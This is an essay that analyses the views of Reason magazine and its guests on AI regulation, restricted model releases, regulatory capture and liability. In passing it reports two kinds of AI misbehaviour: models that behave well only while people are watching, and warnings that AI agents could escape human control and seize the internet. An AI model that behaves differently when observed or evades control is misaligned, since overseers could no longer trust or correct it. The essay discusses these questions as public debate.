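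Verdon replies that defenders get AI too. He told Manifold that the antidote to harmful uses is better AI that strengthens computer networks and biological defences, in a constant contest between attack and defence. This is plausible for software, because a company that runs the same model as its attackers can find its own flaws first and fix them within days, although many customers are slow to install the fix. Biological defence is harder because a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and the infection spreads in the meantime.

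Anthropic partly tested this in April 2026, when it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and they found and patched many vulnerabilities, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Supporters of restriction can fairly argue that this gave defenders a head start they would not have had with an open release.

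Supporters of open access can cite the same events, since Anthropic chose who received the protection and everyone else had to wait. According to Schneier on Security, a British group also found that an OpenAI model already available to the public was just as powerful. If so, the head start was short, and the organisations Anthropic left out may have faced attackers with equally good tools. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, and the public lost access to it for 20 days amid a dispute with the Trump administration. Verdon blamed concentration, telling Manifold that if OpenAI and xAI had also had models as strong as Mythos, "we wouldn't be having this conversation".

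The case for restriction seems stronger to me in the first weeks after a model gains a new way to do harm than once rivals have caught up.

Verdon told Manifold that he used to want no centralisation at all but now thinks some balance is necessary, with a central authority making a few simple choices, much as the Federal Reserve sets an interest rate. He could imagine "some regulation for AI", but he thought every current proposal had the wrong scope and preferred no rules until people understood how the technology works.

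## What the hosts and Reason have said about regulating AI

The guests spoke only for themselves. The hosts expressed their views most clearly in what they published in Reason in 2026, after the podcast ended. Both hosts are sceptical, but Weissmueller argues for a policy, while Wolfe mostly reports the news and questions people's motives.

### Weissmueller's case for libertarian AI

Weissmueller's May 2026 video essay for Reason, *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, begins with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He thought the company was right to object. He also thought Senator Bernie Sanders was wrong to propose a moratorium on new AI data centres, because it would give America's rivals an advantage. He called both slowing AI through regulation and giving the government control of it "dangerous and counterproductive".

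Weissmueller's alternative comes from cryptography. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, argues that engineers should design systems that cannot violate people's rights, because nobody can rely on a government's promise not to. The messaging app Signal, for example, cannot hand over the contents of messages because it cannot read them. Weissmueller similarly wants AI companies to make AI "more libertarian", by which he means training models to refuse orders to spy on citizens or kill innocent people.

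He had good reason to want more than a contract. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes" and restricts autonomous weapons only where human control is required by law, regulation or the department's own policy, which the Pentagon can change.

Experts can check the mathematics behind encryption, but nobody has a comparable guarantee of how a trained model will behave. Weissmueller acknowledges that this is a much harder problem. He interviewed Judd Rosenblatt, whose firm AE Studio works on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Rosenblatt told him that Anthropic's written "constitution" for its models might not last once AI can modify itself.

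Rosenblatt was still optimistic, because alignment research can make AI more useful. For example, researchers trying to align models devised a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI used this technique to make ChatGPT. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to invest in alignment, but mainly in the kind that customers notice. A model that behaves well only while people are watching would sell as well as one that always behaves well. Rosenblatt's firm works for the big AI companies, so he has a stake in more spending on alignment.

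Another gap in Weissmueller's proposal is that, without a law, the companies would decide whether to train their models his way, and they could change their minds. Yet he writes that people can't trust any individual, company or government to protect their liberties indefinitely.

### Wolfe's newsletters

Wolfe writes about AI in Reason's morning newsletter. In *A.I. predictions failing to come true* (July 2026), she noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had softened their warnings about mass unemployment. She suggested that they wanted to avoid alarming people, had been wrong, or had exaggerated earlier to build hype, or perhaps all three. She expected some programming jobs to disappear but warned that executives like to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes.

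In September, Wolfe covered a more serious dispute in Reason's *AI slowdown* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei then called for a global slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Wolfe gave the last word to a critic, the venture capitalist David Sacks, but didn't say whether she agreed with him.

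The hosts don't contradict each other in these pieces, and neither asks for new regulation. Weissmueller treats alignment as an urgent problem and has a solution in mind. Wolfe takes the warnings seriously enough to report them at length, but her own doubts are mostly about the executives. Some of that difference may come from format, since a daily newsletter has less room for a theory than a video essay.

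### Lost benefits and speculative harm

Reason's editor-in-chief, Katherine Mangu-Ward, set out the magazine's general objection in April 2024, when she discussed its June issue on AI with Juliette Sellgren in *Katherine Mangu-Ward on AI* (2024). She asked people to consider the "opportunity cost of our fear", meaning the good things they give up to avoid a bad one. Like Hanson, she used nuclear power as her example. She thought Americans had underestimated both the value of cheap, clean energy and how much safer reactors would become. Weissmueller's example was electricity. An 1889 cartoon showed a dead lineman smouldering in a tangle of wires, and Weissmueller was glad that nobody had responded with a moratorium.

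Supporters of AI rules can accept both examples. Cities made companies insulate or bury their wires, and electricity spread anyway. Kahn (2026) argues more generally, in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a good answer to people who object to safety testing, but it doesn't justify a long pause, which would delay the benefits for everyone, including patients who might die waiting for a treatment.

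The dispute over a pause depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. In Reason's *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026), senior editor Robby Soave asked how Hubinger had arrived at his 10% estimate, and whether he had considered the lives that superintelligence might save. These are fair questions, but Soave also thought most people would want the companies to stop if the risk were really that high. His case therefore holds only if the true figure is much lower, and he has no better way of estimating it than Hubinger does.

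Soave also said that people who think their own systems are dangerous should be more specific. The next day, Amodei warned more specifically that large groups of AI agents might escape human control and seize the internet, possibly within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. His warning is not very testable, because he gave six months as the earliest date, not the most likely one.

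Enforcement is a separate problem. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the Trump administration's AI plan, told Weissmueller that a ban on AI development would require mass surveillance, seizures of private property and capital controls. Tallinn's answer is that only a few organisations can carry out the largest training runs. That argument gets weaker as chips and training methods improve, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller facilities.

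### Who gains from regulation

Reason's other main objection is that rules end up protecting the companies they are meant to restrain. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes this problem, known as regulatory capture, as an industry gaining control or strong influence over its own regulators. The economist George Stigler explained that this happens because a small, organised group with a lot at stake will lobby harder than the public, whose losses are spread thinly over many people.

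Bruce Yandle, another economist, added the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained from the bans because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them.

Yandle applied this to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (June 2024). He began with Altman's May 2023 request that the Senate regulate powerful AI. The subtitle is a question about what happens when the Baptists are also the bootleggers. Altman fit both roles because he was warning of the danger while running a company that might profit from the rules. A large company can easily pay for lawyers and safety audits whose cost would ruin a start-up, and a licensing system could keep new rivals out altogether.

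Soave made a similar point about Meta, which has asked for more regulation of social media. Tosin Akintola noted in Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) that Amodei called for limits on the whole industry while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The usual reply to Akintola's headline is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the race continues anyway. This is plausible, but also convenient for a company that wants to keep racing.

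People's sacrifices are better evidence of their motives. Coxon left his job, and more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). AI companies have also fought regulation. OpenAI lobbied the European Union not to classify its GPT models as high-risk, a classification that would have brought strict legal duties. Mangu-Ward suspected AI executives of seeking favourable rules but doubted that this fully explained their warnings, because in 2024 no company had a secure lead. She said Facebook started asking for regulation only when it was far ahead. By 2026 the leading labs were much better established, so her defence of them is weaker now.

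Legislators can also write bills that put the compliance costs on the largest companies, as California's did with SB 1047 and SB 53. Neither bill would burden a start-up much. Companies could still capture the regulation later by lobbying to change the thresholds or influencing the officials who enforce them.

Reason's writers are most critical of proposals for who should check the AI labs. Amodei suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, as happens in banking. Akintola replied that bank examiners are federal employees, and that a neutral federal agency is hard to imagine in today's politics. Sacks, whom Wolfe quoted, dismissed the non-profit evaluator METR as too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. Akintola and Sacks may both be right about the risk of bias, but if that rules out both government and private evaluators, nobody is left to check the labs. A better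 answer is to have several evaluators publish their methods so that outsiders can find their mistakes.

### Whether existing law is enough

Sacks also argued that AI companies don't need a special regulator to make them careful. He said a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous product-liability claims, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. In his view, alignment is partly just "giving customers what they want".

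Libertarians often argue more broadly that fraud and defamation are illegal whatever tool a person uses, so AI needs no laws of its own. This argument works fairly well for those offences. Someone defamed by a chatbot's output can identify the statement and claim damages, although courts may still have to decide whether the user or the developer is responsible.

It has the same weakness as Verdon's liability proposal in a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage. Ball, who opposes most proposed AI rules, conceded to Wiblin that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with very unlikely disasters, and that government is best placed to handle such risks.

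### The government's own use of AI

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, was extremely worried about governments using AI for surveillance, and she thought he was right. Governments already collect more data than their staff can read, which has given people some accidental privacy, but AI can sort through it all. According to its contents list, Reason's June 2024 issue also had an article on AI in war, whose subtitle predicted that "bureaucrats in cubicles" would kill more people than Terminator robots.

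This argument has more evidence behind it than Reason's others. Weissmueller writes that AI tools from Palantir helped the US military plan its capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped the government track undocumented immigrants. But a danger that already exists is not necessarily larger than one that hasn't arrived yet, and a country can guard against both.

People who want AI rules can also reply that surveillance is a reason to pass laws. Under OpenAI's contract, for example, a promise to allow only lawful uses restricts surveillance only as much as the law does. The lack of an AI statute didn't stop the government from acting either. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model without specific legal authority or a fixed threshold for doing so. Ball called the result "informal,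 highly improvised". A statute could at least define when officials may block a model and let a company challenge them in court.

Akintola answers that Congress might grant far too much power. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down AI systems that the government considers powerful. The objection is strong against that bill, but much weaker against a law that requires companies to publish their safety plans or one that forbids the government to use AI for mass surveillance.

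### Dean Ball's change of position

Ball shares much of Reason's scepticism but came to support a state AI law. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% but still thought most proposals for governing AI were premature.

Ball's main concern was path dependency. Once a law exists, companies and officials organise themselves around it, which makes it hard to change even if it was a mistake. Ball gave open-source AI as an example. It might prevent a few companies from becoming dangerously powerful, or it might turn out to be terrible, and he didn't think anyone knew enough to decide. He also expected rules based on the computing power used in training to become outdated, and he preferred regulating companies to regulating particular models.

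Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, after he was impressed by the new capabilities of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, about two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 was also the lighter bill, so Ball's support for it doesn't mean he came to regret opposing SB 1047.

Ball's approach depends on evidence of danger appearing before the damage. That happened with reasoning models, and California had a new law about a year later. An engineered virus could spread around the world in far less time. Ball partly allows for this by supporting measures that would be useful in many possible futures, such as requiring synthetic DNA companies to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences.

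### Reason's programmes in September 2026

Coxon's resignation made AI risk a main subject on two of Reason's other podcasts within a week. On 10 September, Soave and the reporter Christian Britschgi spent 21 minutes of *Freed Up* on whether AI will kill everyone, according to Reason's episode notes. In his article, published the next day, Soave called the fear of AI misguided but rejected the theory, which Musk had promoted, that the people spreading that fear were running a "psyop", or organised deception. He urged his own side to avoid paranoia and bad faith.

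On 14 September, *The Reason Roundtable* opened with nearly 22 minutes on AI. Mangu-Ward, Gillespie, Peter Suderman and Matt Welch discussed whether to take the labs' warnings seriously, and whether regulation would reduce real risks or just shield the biggest companies from competition. In its notes, Reason doesn't attribute answers to any of the four. The segment was notably longer than the three-minute chapter on superintelligence in Piper's interview.

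Reason has become more willing to discuss the dangers of AI since 2023. That June, Bailey wrote an article against pausing AI research, which Reason's *Doom* topic page lists with the line "Doomsayers have a long track record of being wrong." In April 2024, Mangu-Ward said that what gave her most pause was that some people building AI seemed scared of it. In 2026, Weissmueller wrote that many serious researchers worried about losing control. The change is only partial, because Reason had already let Tallinn make his case in 2023 and Soave still thinks the fear is mistaken.

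Reason's view of regulation has hardly changed. In *We're Moving Too Slow on AI* (2025), Gillespie interviewed the technologist Pablos Holman, who warned that slowing down would leave the future to gatekeepers. In June 2026, Gillespie wrote an article titled "The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!"
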